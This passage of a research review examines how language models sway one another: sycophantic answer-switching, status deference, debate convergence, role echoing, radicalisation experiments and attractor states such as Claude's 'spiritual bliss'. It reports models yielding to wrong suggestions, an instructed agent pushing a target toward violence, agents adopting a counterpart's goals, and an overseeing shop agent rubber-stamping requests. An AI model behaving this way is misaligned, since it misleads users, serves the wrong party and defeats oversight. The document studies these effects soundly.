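This suggests that Qwen was mostly repeating the earlier answer it was shown, rather than reacting against its opponent. Suppose a model answers "literal" in three of ten attempts alone. If it is then shown "sarcastic" as its own earlier answer and repeats that every time, its probability of answering "literal" falls from 0.3 to 0. This drop counts as backfiring, even if the model would have done the same without any opposing message. Ni and Zou's Qwen3.5-4B also gave in far more often once its first answer was hidden. But removing the earlier answer barely changed Llama 70B's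 backfiring score, which went from −0.27 to −0.23.

### Sycophancy, selective agreement or evidence

A common explanation for why models change their answers is sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whoever they are talking to, right or wrong. Researchers often trace it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a part of post-training in which people rate a model's replies and developers train it to give the kind those people prefer. If sycophancy were the whole explanation, the model's certainty and the quality of the opposing argument should make little difference to whether it changes its answer.

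A model's certainty affects whether a message changes its answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, asked seven models, including GPT-5.4, the same multiple-choice questions 50 or 100 times. They measured uncertainty as entropy, H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a), where p(a) is the share of attempts in which the model chose answer a. H is 0 if the model always gives the same answer and 1 if it splits evenly between two. They then had the model answer a four-option version of the question and asked it to choose between its original answer and a fifth option, which was always wrong and came with no supporting argument.

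On economics questions, the models switched to a wrong option suggested by a user 10% of the time when their earlier answers had been fully consistent and 38% of the time when they hadn't. The rates were 7% and 77% for Llama 3.3 70B, and 5.5% and 22% for GPT-5.4. Guo and colleagues call switching from a fully consistent answer "pure sycophancy". That label is doubtful, because consistent models also switched more often when the wrong option was plausible, which we wouldn't expect if they were simply trying to please the user. Models may also respond differently when the suggestion comes from another model.

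A model can be easier to move on the questions it is unsure about, while some models are easy to move on almost everything. The finding that uncertain models give way more often is therefore compatible with the example of Gemma 27B. Guo and colleagues compared questions within each model, while Laustsen and colleagues compared different models. Laustsen's detailed results often also show that a model gives way more on questions it is unsure about. When Gemma 27B opposed GPT-OSS 20B on sentiment, the influence score was 0.53 or 0.71, depending on the direction, for texts that GPT-OSS had labelled consistently, and 0.81 or 0.91 for texts it had labelled both ways.

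Another explanation is selective agreement, meaning that models accept some opinions much more readily than others. This explanation comes from a simulated debate about the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same after its crew has replaced every part. Each of 140 agents, running on Mistral 7B or Llama 3 8B, had an assigned opinion from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). In each exchange, one agent argued for its opinion and the other could move one step toward it. Cau, Pansanella and colleagues (2025) first described the agents as agreeable and sycophantic in *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs*. By August 2025 they had changed their interpretation and published the study as *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*.

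The new interpretation is based on which opinions the agents accepted. In a fuller analysis, Cau and colleagues found that Mistral agents accepted a peer's opinion more than 60% of the time when it was more favourable to the statement than their own, but as little as 20% of the time when it was less favourable. Llama agents showed the same tendency less strongly. An agent that simply deferred to its peer would have accepted both kinds of opinion equally often.

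This is good evidence against indiscriminate deference to peers, but not against general agreeableness. The researchers ran the debate with two opposite statements, that the ship is the same and that it is completely different. Mistral agents came to agree with whichever statement they were given. They may have been deferring to the statement rather than to one another, which would be a form of the acquiescence bias that affects opinion surveys. Llama agents came to agree with the first statement but mildly disagreed with the second.

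Models may also change their answers because they treat a peer's message as evidence, in which case better arguments and more reliable sources should have more influence. Laustsen and colleagues tested the effect of the arguments by swapping the labels and explanations of two models, so that each saw its own answer as the peer's and the peer's as its own. On sarcasm, the opposing answer's influence score on GPT-OSS 20B rose from 0.11 when the answer came from Llama 70B to 0.39 when it was really GPT-OSS's own. For Llama, the score fell from 0.58 to 0.43 after the swap. Both models gave more weight to GPT-OSS's explanations, whether these were presented as the model's own or the peer's. GPT-OSS's explanations averaged 23 words, compared with 7 for Llama's.

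A message's influence depends on its source as well as its content. Batra and colleagues found that the same text had a substantially different influence when they attributed it to the model itself rather than to another agent. A peer's stated track record also affected all three models more than its professional status did, as it should if the models are judging how likely the peer is to be right.

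Results on political opinion are more mixed. In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) had four older open-weight models rate political statements from −2 to 2, with and without a single argument. Mistral's average rating was −0.28 without an argument, 0.79 with one in favour and −0.58 with one against. Stronger arguments had more effect, and some ratings barely moved, such as those for the claim that governments should penalise businesses that mislead the public. This pattern looks like weighing evidence, although Kaur considers the shifts a sign of sycophancy. Neither explanation fits well with the rise in Llama 3.2's average rating, from −0.31 to 0.07, after arguments against the statements.

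Arguments also have more effect than a stated opinion alone. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 assistants in five-turn conversations with a simulated user. At the median, assistants sided with whichever position the user took 50% of the time when the user asked for their opinion and 79% of the time when the user argued. Flattery alone doesn't explain the increase, but an assistant that accepts the case for a policy from one user and the case against it from another isn't weighing the evidence well.

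The accuracy results from Laustsen and colleagues support the same conclusion. Reading a peer's answer generally improved performance on sarcasm, the hardest task, but reduced it on sentiment, where the text gave models clearer evidence. Together, the findings suggest that models respond to the content of a message but often give it too much weight, perhaps partly because of sycophancy.

### When the peer has higher status

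People tend to give extra weight to what their superiors say, and models can show the same bias. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026) assigned pairs of agents to 14 workplace relationships, such as principal and teacher or head chef and sous chef. One agent tried to change the other's position on a topic suited to their roles, starting from an argument in an existing set of dialogues. GPT-5 judged whether the listener had been persuaded, and the researchers compared how often superiors and subordinates succeeded.

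| Model | Subordinate persuades superior | Superior persuades subordinate | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Medium | 18.3% | 24.7% | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.5% | 26.6% | 6.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25.0% | 30.9% | 5.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 19.5% | 23.2% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5 | 15.7% | 18.2% | 2.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.9% | 18.5% | 1.6 |

Superiors succeeded more often on every model, but the effect was modest and generally smaller in larger models. Human annotators agreed with GPT-5's verdicts in only about 80% of the conversations they checked, so the smallest differences may not be meaningful. The conversations lasted 10 to 15 turns, but the gap had appeared by the fifth. Because the speaker's and listener's ranks always changed together, the study can't show whether superiors were more persuasive or subordinates more susceptible.

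The source of the bias is also uncertain. If models learned it from training on people's preferences, that training should increase it. Vijjini and colleagues compared Mistral 7B and OLMo 32B before and after preference training and found no significant change. The gap went from 3.4 to 3.8 points for Mistral and from 2.7 to 2.9 for OLMo. Vijjini suggests in Science News' *AI may respond differently to bosses and subordinates* that models copy the dynamics of real conversations in their training data. That would also fit the role-play objection, since a model asked to play a subordinate may defer because deferring is part of the role.

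The researchers also tried to remove the bias by describing it in the prompt and telling the agents not to show it. With GPT-5, this reduced the gap between superiors' and subordinates' success rates from 2.5 percentage points to 0.2. But it also made the agents almost impossible to persuade, with superiors succeeding only 1.8% of the time and subordinates 1.6%.

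## What happens when two models argue at length

A single message can change only the model that reads it. In a longer exchange, each reply becomes part of the other model's context, so both models can change, and each responds to text it helped shape. For example, if one model softens its claim about electric cars, the other no longer has the original claim to argue against and may soften its own claim too.

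In the experiment by Simhi and colleagues, the two opposing copies of a model chose A or B at the same time in each round. With Ministral 3 14B, a small open-weight model, about half of the scenarios included a round in which both copies switched their choice. If they had disagreed beforehand, they swapped sides and still disagreed. In that case, a researcher who followed only one copy would have recorded a successful persuasion, while one who checked only whether the pair agreed would have recorded no change.

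People and chatbots also influence each other. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, tracked both sides of such conversations and found that people and models changed their positions less often as the conversation went on. From about the 21st turn, both mostly kept the positions they had.

### What each extra turn adds

Most of the change tends to come early. *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (2025) put nine older models through three rounds of persuasion on multiple-choice questions, and the first round had the largest effect. Later turns can still change a model's position. When Nogueira and colleagues checked 289 of their five-turn conversations turn by turn, the assistant kept the same position throughout in only 31.5%. Assistants most often started neutral and then took a side, usually the user's.

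Simhi and colleagues offer a simple description of why the change slows down. Suppose that in each round a disagreeing pair has a fixed chance b of reaching agreement, and an agreeing pair has a fixed chance a of falling out again. If every pair starts in disagreement, the share that agrees after t rounds is

p(t) = b / (a + b) × [1 − (1 − a − b)^t]

With b = 0.3 and a = 0.1, 30% of pairs agree after one round, 48% after two and 69% after five, and the share never passes 75%. The rise can slow even if the arguments stay just as strong, because fewer pairs are left to convert. Across three open-weight models and five sets of questions, this formula's predictions were off from the actual agreement rate by 7 percentage points on average, compared with 12 when assuming the same rate in every round.

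After ten rounds, 61% of Gemma 4 12B pairs disagreed, compared with 25% of Qwen3.5-9B pairs and 18% of Ministral pairs. The paper is inconsistent about whether these are shares of all conversations or only of those that began in disagreement, but Gemma pairs disagreed far more often either way. The prompts told the models that it is natural and good to revise a view in response to strong arguments, which may have raised the agreement rates.

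More turns may also firm up a change of position that a model has already stated. When a model switched to its partner's option, its internal activity still differed from that of models that had agreed from the start. The difference shrank over the next three turns, and the models hedged more than usual after switching. This pattern appeared only when the researchers pooled many conversations, because the internal signal fluctuated too much within a single conversation to be useful.

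### Turning a debate into points

A choice between A and B shows a model's position but not how it argues. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) tracked the whole text of each reply. They ran 20-turn debates on 20 topics, including school uniforms, zoos and the death penalty. They used system prompts to tell one agent that it believed the case for a proposal and the other that it believed the case against.

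To compare replies, the researchers used an embedding model, a program that turns a passage into a list of numbers. Theirs produced 384 numbers per reply, which act as the coordinates of a point. Passages with similar meaning and wording tend to land close together. They then subtracted each topic's average point from the replies on that topic, so that a reply about zoos wouldn't seem far from one about uniforms just because it mentioned animals.

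They also needed to know where each model would have ended up without a different model to talk to, so they used self-play, a debate between two copies of the same model, and took the final reply as that model's baseline for the topic. Unlike in the no-discussion control, the copies read each other's replies, so comparing self-play with a mixed pair shows the effect of having a different partner rather than the effect of debating itself.

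When a model debated a copy of itself, the exchange often drifted toward that model's typical habits. Nemotron 3 Nano, an Nvidia model, repeated emphatic slogans, and GPT-4o mini exchanged compliments with itself. The runaway enthusiasm of two Claude copies is an extreme case of this drift. Ko and Geiping call the patterns these debates settled into "attractors", after the states that a physical system settles into. The patterns looked similar when the researchers gave the models neutral roles instead of opposing ones, and when they repeated some of the debates.

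The regions are less distinct than the paper suggests. Its main test divides the average squared distance between a model's end points and its nearest rival's by the spread of the model's own end points, and counts any ratio above 1 as separation. But the average distance already includes that spread, so the ratio can't fall below 1. Two models with identical end points would score 2, and four of the eight models scored less than that. A more informative check, which runs from −1 to 1 and rises as clusters become more distinct, gave 0.07 for end points grouped by model and −0.03 for end points grouped by topic. Model identity does affect where a debate ends, but the baselines are loose, overlapping regions.

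### Pull and contraction

Ko and Geiping used the baselines to measure how far a partner moved each model. Call the baselines of models A and B s_A and s_B, and their end points when they debate each other m_A and m_B. The pull on A toward its partner is

pull on A = (m_A − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²

The dot product in the numerator keeps only the part of A's movement that lies along the line to B's baseline. A pull of 0 means no movement in that direction, 1 means that A went all the way, and a negative value means that it moved away. Pair contraction measures how much closer together the two models ended than their baselines are:

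contraction = 1 − |m_A − m_B| / |s_A − s_B|

Suppose the space has only two dimensions, A's baseline is (0, 0) and B's is (10, 0). After they debate, A ends at (2, 1) and B at (5, 0). A has moved 2 of the 10 units toward B, a pull of 0.2. Its 1 unit of sideways movement doesn't count toward the pull. B has moved 5 of the 10 units toward A, a pull of 0.5, so A influenced B more than B influenced A. The distance between them has fallen from 10 to √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, a drop of about 68%.

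In the real debates, the gap between the two models shrank by an average of 23.6% across 17 pairings. It shrank by 68% between GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, both from OpenAI, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended up about as far apart as their baselines. A model paired with a different one usually moved part of the way toward its partner but kept some of its own habits.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was the hardest model to move, with an average pull of 0.27. All five of its partners moved further toward Haiku than Haiku moved toward them, although the difference with Qwen 3.5 was too small to be certain. GPT-4.1 nano was the easiest to move, at 0.67, but it debated only GPT-4o mini, so it might move less with other partners. Nemotron, which had several partners, was close behind at 0.59.

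A strong pull doesn't always bring two models together. Nemotron moved much further toward Haiku's baseline than Haiku moved toward Nemotron's, yet the distance between them shrank by only 4%. This can happen because models also move sideways, rather than along the line between their baselines. Across all the pairings, sideways movement averaged 0.82 times the distance between the baselines. Most of that was ordinary variation, since the differences between a model's self-play end points on different topics would have produced 0.75.

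Ordinary variation could also inflate pull, and the paper doesn't correct for it. If a model's self-play debate happened to end somewhere unusual, a repeat would probably end somewhere more typical, and that alone could count as movement toward the partner. This would most affect models whose debates end in widely scattered places. Of the seven models, GPT-4.1 nano and Nemotron had the most scattered end points in the mixed debates. Haiku's end points were also scattered, so its low pull is harder to attribute to ordinary variation.

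### Style and stance

A point in this space reflects everything about a reply, so a model that moves toward its partner could have adopted the partner's opinion, tone or habit of writing in bold. Ko and Geiping measured style and stance separately to find out which.

Another model, GPT-OSS 20B, scored the style of each message. Haiku often stopped arguing to comment on the conversation itself, which made up about a third of what it did in self-play. Its partners did this about 15 percentage points more often, on average, with Haiku than with copies of themselves. In a debate about banning phones in schools, Haiku asked whether the two had tested their consensus or were only reinforcing it. Gemini Flash Lite praised the observation and began analysing the conversation in the same way. Flattery also spread, and Gemini Flash Lite, Qwen 3.5 and GPT-4o mini increased it most in their partners.

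Other work suggests that this kind of imitation is common. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, prompted two models to write in different styles and found that their sentence structures grew more alike as they talked. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) reports that open models match the style of the text in their context, often more closely than people do. A model can pick up its partner's style without accepting any of its arguments.

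Ko and Geiping's debates also became friendlier. The judge scored how far each message agreed with the one before it, from −1 (outright rejection) to 1 (full endorsement). The average rose from 0.28 in the opening turns to 0.69 in the last three, while the share of content that rebutted the partner fell from 16% to 6%. The higher scores don't necessarily mean that the two sides reached agreement on the topic, because each score measures agreement only with the previous message, which may contain little except thanks late in a debate.

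The researchers measured stance by asking each agent after every turn to rate six statements about the topic from 1 to 5. The results varied by model. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to drift toward neutral from either side, though some GPT agents that started as opponents became supportive. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout. The text of Grok's replies for and against a proposal grew more similar, while its stated positions remained apart. The evidence for transfer is therefore better for style than for stance. An agent's stance could also soften because it stopped keeping to its assigned role, as may have happened with the Claude agents in the electric-car study.

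### Taking on the partner's role

An agent can also pick up its partner's goals. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) paired a customer agent with a seller agent in car sales, hotel booking and supply-chain purchasing. Sometimes the customer began to talk like the seller, for instance by offering a room package instead of choosing one. The researchers call this echoing, and it occurred in about 5% to 70% of completed conversations, depending on the model, starting at turn 7.6 on average. Gemini 2.5 Flash echoed in 64% to 73% of conversations and GPT-5 in 2% to 10%.

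Echoing was easy to miss because 93% of all conversations ended in a deal. A customer agent that has started to account for the hotel's interests can still book a room, but it may not be the one its owner would want. Models that reasoned before replying echoed only slightly less often than those that didn't (33% compared with 38%). Making each agent state its role in every reply cut the rate to about 9% in the GPT and Claude models.

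The software that connects the agents may cause part of the problem. *SPASM* (2026) found frequent echoing when the conversation history given to each agent simply joined all the messages together, and none with an alternative layout. An agent may lose track of which messages are its own if the history doesn't make this clear. Other causes probably contribute, since Shekkizhar and colleagues kept a separate history for each agent and still found echoing.

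### Two models debate climate change

Siahkamari and colleagues measured only stance, in 480 debates about the cause of climate change. They paired GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in every combination. One agent in each debate had no assigned side, and the researchers told the other to argue for human activity, for natural processes or from a neutral position. Both agents rated their own views before the debate, after each round and at the end, on a scale from 0 (natural processes) to 6 (human activity). Half of the debates used the statement that human activity was the cause and half used the opposite statement, with the scores reversed to match.

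Each row of the table averages 120 debates. A positive shift is toward human activity, and the gap is the distance between the two agents' ratings.

| Agent with no assigned side | Agent with an assigned position | Shift of unassigned agent | Shift of assigned agent | Gap before | Gap after | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luna | Luna | −0.11 | +1.23 | 1.47 | 0.21 | −1.26 |
| Gemini | Gemini | −0.63 | +0.07 | 1.85 | 1.60 | −0.25 |
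| Luna | Gemini | +0.03 | −0.79 | 2.20 | 3.03 | +0.83 |
| Gemini | Luna | −0.93 | +1.16 | 1.63 | 2.33 | +0.70 |

Two Luna agents nearly closed the gap between them. The change for two Gemini agents is uncertain (95% confidence interval −0.69 to +0.19). The gap widened in both mixed pairings, and those intervals exclude zero. The average gap across all the debates was 1.79 both before and after, so pooling them would have hidden these differences.

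Much of the movement seems to depend on the model that moved rather than on its partner. When Luna had an assigned position, it shifted toward human activity by 1.23 points against another Luna and by 1.16 against Gemini. Without an assigned side, Luna started at 5.91, close to the top of the scale, and barely moved. A likely explanation is that Luna drifted back to its usual view from the position the prompt had imposed. Unassigned Gemini agents shifted toward natural processes with either partner. The study had no control condition without discussion, so it can't show how much of either shift the partner caused.

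In half of the debates, the researchers also instructed the assigned agent to manipulate and persuade the other. This had no consistent effect. The gap widened by 0.23 points on average without the instruction and narrowed by 0.21 with it, but that difference could be due to chance. No single pairing showed a clear effect either. The instruction didn't suggest any tactics, so these results don't rule out that a specific persuasion technique would work.

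The agents accepted each other's arguments far more often than they changed their ratings. In each reply after the opening message, an agent had to accept, reject or ignore what its partner had just argued, and agents accepted about 90% of the time. The researchers kept a running score that moved one point toward the partner's for each acceptance and one point away for each rejection. This score matched the agent's own rating only about a third of the time and differed from it by roughly 1.4 points on average. The one-point step is arbitrary, which must account for some of the mismatch, but an agent can evidently accept many of its partner's arguments while keeping its overall view.

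### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Ko and Geiping found that different models usually end up closer together, while Siahkamari and colleagues found that they move apart. The findings are compatible because the studies use different baselines. Siahkamari and colleagues compare the models' final positions with their ratings before the debate, while Ko and Geiping compare them with where each model ends up after debating a copy of itself.

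Suppose two models start with ratings of 4 and 5. After debating copies of themselves, they end at 2 and 6, but after debating each other, they end at 3 and 6. The gap between them has grown from 1 to 3, so by Siahkamari's measure they have moved apart. But their self-play baselines are 4 points apart, so relative to those baselines the gap has shrunk by 25%. Debating the second model reduced the first model's drift from 2 points to 1 but did not eliminate it.

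The studies also measure different things. An embedding may place two replies close together because they share a tone, a structure and most of their vocabulary, even if one supports a claim and the other opposes it. A rating from 0 to 6 would reflect only their disagreement. When Ko and Geiping asked about stance, they also found that mixed pairs don't reliably converge. The rise in agreement they found from one message to the next resembles the high acceptance rate in the climate debates, which left the average gap unchanged.

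Some of the difference could still come from the choice of models and topics. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite appears in both papers, and the question of what causes climate change has a well-established answer, unlike most of the policy questions Ko and Geiping used. Luna may return to that answer whatever its partner argues, but its position on school uniforms might change more easily.

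## What happens when two models already agree

When two models start out in agreement, neither has an opposing view to object to, as it would in a debate. Each may then push the other further in the direction they both lean.

### How agreement can build on itself

Suppose a chatbot writes that electric-car subsidies are probably worth their cost, and a second chatbot with the same leaning agrees and adds a reason. The first chatbot's context now contains its own claim, the second's agreement and a new argument, but no counterargument, so its next statement may well be a little firmer. In this process, called reinforcement, each model returns a slightly stronger version of what it received.

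Small increases can add up quickly. If a leaning starts at 0.2 on a scale from −1 to +1 and grows by 10% each turn, its strength after t turns is

x(t) = 0.2 × 1.1^t

After eight turns the leaning is 0.43, more than double where it began. The 10% growth per turn is an illustration, not a measured rate, and it couldn't continue for long, because the leaning would pass +1, the top of the scale, by the 17th turn. In a real conversation, the models might also run out of stronger things to say, change the subject or fall back on habits from their training.

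### Strengthening a belief an agent already holds

In *AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization*, Seckin, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested whether one agent, the influencer, could make the beliefs of another, the target, more extreme. Both agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B. The target played one of 3,309 human personas, each based on a respondent to the 2024 General Social Survey, a large survey of American adults. The influencer first chatted with the target to find a belief that was important to it, such as that time outdoors improves wellbeing. The target then picked the belief least important to it from a list of ten, which included that violets are more appealing than roses and that tea is more relaxing than coffee.

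The two agents then talked for 30 turns. In the "resonance" condition, the influencer tried to make the target more extreme about the important belief. In the "persuasion" condition, it did the same with the unimportant one. Each condition had a control in which the influencer discussed the same belief neutrally. Every five turns, the researchers asked the target six questions and kept the answers out of the conversation:

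- how important the belief was to it, on a five-point scale
- how warmly it felt toward the belief's supporters and opponents, each from 0 to 100
- how much money it would give each month to support the belief
- how many hours a week it would spend on the belief
- whether it would join a protest for the belief that might turn violent
- whether it would go to war to defend the belief

Both conditions produced more extreme answers than their controls on all six measures, although persuasion increased support for violent protest only slightly, and only after about ten turns. To compare the conditions, the researchers calculated

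Δ = (resonance − its control) − (persuasion − its control)

For example, if resonance added 20 hours a week to the target's commitment and persuasion added 6, Δ would be 14. Δ was positive on every measure, so strengthening an existing belief worked better than promoting a new one. Repeating the experiment with Qwen3-8B gave the same pattern.

The two kinds of belief differ in more than their importance to the target, which weakens the comparison. A persona could plausibly give money to help families in financial trouble, but going to war over tea is implausible. A fairer test would use the same belief with personas that care about it to different degrees.

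The controls may also exaggerate the effects. Under its instructions, the influencer would spend 80 hours a week and $10,000 a month on the belief, while the control version would spend no time or money on it. If the influencers mentioned these figures, some targets may simply have moved their own answers closer to them.

Seckin and colleagues also tested whether the change spread to related beliefs. Before the main conversation, each target had named a second belief that fitted with its important one. After resonance, answers about this related belief also became more extreme, while answers about the unimportant belief stayed low and fairly stable. The researchers take this as a sign that the agents' beliefs are connected, as people's are. But some of the pairs were close to paraphrases. One target's important belief was that satisfying jobs make a big difference to wellbeing, and its related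 belief was that meaningful work is essential for mental health and happiness. A model could give similar answers to such similar sentences without having a wider system of beliefs.

The influencer's tactics mattered less than whether it tried to radicalise the target at all. The researchers compared eight versions of the resonance instructions, including flattery, emotional support and unverified claims. All eight beat the control, but none was the most effective on every measure. Most of the increases came early and then levelled off or partly reversed, unlike the steady growth in the 10% example.

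Because the targets were playing people, the answers describe what a character would do. Llama itself has no money to donate and can't go to war. Toward the end of the conversations, 6% to 8% of the answers under resonance included an explanation that the speaker was an AI and couldn't do such things. Removing these answers didn't change the overall pattern, but the remaining ones may still show a model writing an increasingly fervent character. The influencer was also instructed to push, with its own position fixed at the extreme. The study therefore shows that a partner instructed to push can intensify a belief, but it doesn't show that two like-minded agents would do this to each other by accident.

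### Two copies of Claude

The best-known case of unprompted drift between like-minded models involves Claude Opus 4. In the model's 2025 system card, which describes its tests and behaviour, Anthropic reported connecting two copies of the model with minimal instructions, such as "You have complete freedom". In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other effusively and used spiritual or poetic language. By the 30th turn, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, strings of emojis or nearly empty messages.

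Across 200 conversations of 30 turns, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation and "eternal" 54 times. One conversation contained 2,725 spiral emojis. Anthropic called this pattern a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

Opus 4 drifted into the same state even when it had a specific task or role instead of a free conversation. This happened within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests. One of these conversations began with plans for a criminal network and ended with phrases in the style of Zen Buddhism.

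When the copies could end the conversation, they usually did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they had not reached the spiritual stage. This makes it less likely that they were trying to reach bliss. Opus 4 described the conversations as joyful when Anthropic showed it the transcripts, but a model can describe a state approvingly without having tried to reach it.

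*The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains the drift as two models reinforcing each other's tendencies. Anthropic presumably trained Claude to be compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the essay suggests that this made Claude "kind of a hippie", slightly inclined to talk about consciousness and bliss. The inclination would rarely matter with a human user, but a second Claude shares it, so it grows with each reply. This account fits the finding that conversation length matters, although nobody has tested it directly. In the interview *Claude Finds God*, the Anthropic researchers Bowman and Fish could also only guess at the cause.

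Later Claude models mostly end up on other topics. For the 2026 system card of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns with each of several models. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations but in fewer than 5% of those of Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and the conversations also ended differently.

| Model | Notable ending | Share of conversations |
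|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Spiritual bliss | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Exchange of single emojis | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Exchange of single emojis | 57% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Circular discussion of being unable to end the conversation | 55% |

Anthropic found no spiritual bliss endings in any model from the Claude 4.5 generation onward, but *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports otherwise. A judge model assigned the paper's dialogues to six phases, the last two being spiritual convergence and "symbolic compression". Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached these two phases in the first half of the dialogue and stayed there, as did Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. Different definitions may explain some of the conflict. For example, a judge could class an exchange of bare emojis as symbolic compression, while Anthropic counts it separately from spiritual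 bliss.

If models from four developers reach this state, Claude's particular character can't be the whole explanation. But not every model reaches it. The Alignment Forum post *models have some pretty funny attractor states* describes two copies of GPT-5.2 that drifted into designing things instead. In one conversation they kept revising a template for a "Growth Contract", each asking the other for personal details that neither had. The copies seem to have reinforced each other's habit of being helpful rather than a shared belief.

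Agents with a job to do have drifted in similar ways. The Decoder reported that two Claude agents running a small shop, Claudius and its boss, Seymour Cash, spent nights exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" instead of working on sales. Seymour Cash also approved Claudius's requests to give customers special deals about eight times as often as it refused them, so adding a second agent did little to check the first.

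### Echo chambers that change sides

Two chatbots that agree don't always reinforce each other's views. *Unmasking conversational bias in AI multiagent systems* (Coppolillo, Manco and Aiello, 2026) found that when two strongly conservative agents talked to each other, they often didn't stay conservative. Both agents in a pair ran on the same model and started with the same strong opinion, either liberal or conservative, on one of eight American political topics, such as gun control or healthcare. They then exchanged 20 messages. The study covered nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, with 50 conversations for each combination of model, topic and side, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to play conservatives.

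Another model, Llama 3 70B, rated the opinion in each message on a five-point scale. The researchers counted a drift when an agent that had started on one side wrote a message supporting the other. Liberal pairs seldom drifted, but conservative pairs often did, after only a few messages in most models. When two agents using Mixtral, an open-weight model, discussed climate change, 92% of the conservative conversations included a drift and none of the liberal ones did. Results were similar in larger groups.

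The choice of classifier affected these figures. When Gemini 2.0 Flash classified the same climate conversations, it found drift in 93% of the conservative ones and 30% of the liberal ones, a smaller asymmetry than before. Climate change is also an unusual topic, because the conservative agents had to dispute that human activity is the main cause of global warming. When they abandoned that position, they moved toward the scientific evidence as well as liberal opinion.

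Deference to a partner can't explain the first drift in a conversation, since the partner had expressed only the shared view until then. Telling agents to be very protective of their opinions didn't prevent the drift, and no conversation was long enough to push the original instructions out of the model's context. The most likely explanation is that the models have a liberal default, which gradually outweighs the assigned role. Claude Opus 5 agents in the electric-car study may also have been moving toward a default when their views converged even without discussion.

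Once an agent had drifted, the experiment's software rewrote its system prompt to match its new opinion, which helped make the change stick. An agent that wrote one liberal message was then instructed to hold a more liberal view. How often agents first drifted is therefore better evidence of the models' own tendencies than how far they eventually moved.

Coppolillo and colleagues also gave single agents the same roles and asked each one to rate its agreement with a statement typical of its side. Most models answered in character, and only Gemma 1.1 and GPT-3.5 showed a clear liberal leaning. This suggests that a developer who tests a model only with a questionnaire could miss a bias that appears in conversation.

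However, the contrast is probably less sharp than it looks. The researchers averaged the single agents' scores over ten answers, but scored each conversation by the largest deviation in any message. A maximum over 20 messages will usually exceed an average, even if the model is equally biased in both settings. The single agents also chose from fixed options, while the pairs wrote freely. As in the electric-car study, some of the change may come from writing arguments rather than from reading a partner's.

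### Amplification and return to the default

Two models that agree can therefore move for two different reasons. One is amplification, in which each model strengthens the view it receives. The other is a return to the default, in which each model drifts toward the position it would take without an assigned role, whatever its partner thinks. Both can operate in the same conversation. If x is the pair's current leaning and d is the model's default, a simple description is

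next x = x + g·x − k·(x − d)

where g is the strength of amplification and k is the strength of the pull toward the default. Suppose two agents start at +0.8, on the conservative side, and their model's default is mildly liberal, at −0.3. With g = 0.1 and k = 0.3, their leaning falls to 0.55 after one turn and 0.35 after two, and it crosses zero on the fifth. It eventually settles at −0.45, further to the liberal side than the default itself, because the agents begin to amplify their new view once they have changed sides. These values are invented, but they show how agreement could first slow a change of opinion and then exaggerate it.

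The two Claude copies' behavior could reflect either amplification or a return to their default, because they shared that default and each had a partner that reinforced it. Comparing like-minded pairs that start on opposite sides is more informative. Amplification should move each pair further out in its own direction, while a return to the default should bring all the pairs toward the same place. Coppolillo and colleagues compared opposite sides, but their agents started at the ends of the scale, so any change in their scores had to be inward. Seckin and colleagues found movement outward, but their setup included an influencer whose instructions kept its position fixed. A clearer test would start like-minded pairs at moderate positions on both sides and leave both agents in each pair free to change.

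## How groups of agents settle on one view

Unlike a model talking with just one other, an agent in a larger group can see how many of its peers hold each view. Those numbers can change its answer even when no one gives a reason, and a group can become unanimous about something none of its members had a view on beforehand.

### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, tested this with two meaningless opinions, named "k" and "z". Half the agents in a group started with each opinion. The software repeatedly picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the others with their current opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The prompt called the others "friends" but didn't tell the agent to agree with them or offer any reward. The agent had no memory of earlier rounds and couldn't see its own previous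 choice.

The names had to be meaningless because models prefer some words to others. When the options were "yes" and "no", the models strongly favoured "yes". Even letters produced a slight bias, so the researchers randomly swapped the two names during the run.

In groups of 50, each agent chose about ten times. Groups running on Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, while groups running on Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B groups moved toward agreement but didn't reach it in the time allowed.

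For nearly all ten models tested, the chance that an agent picks the first opinion is close to

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

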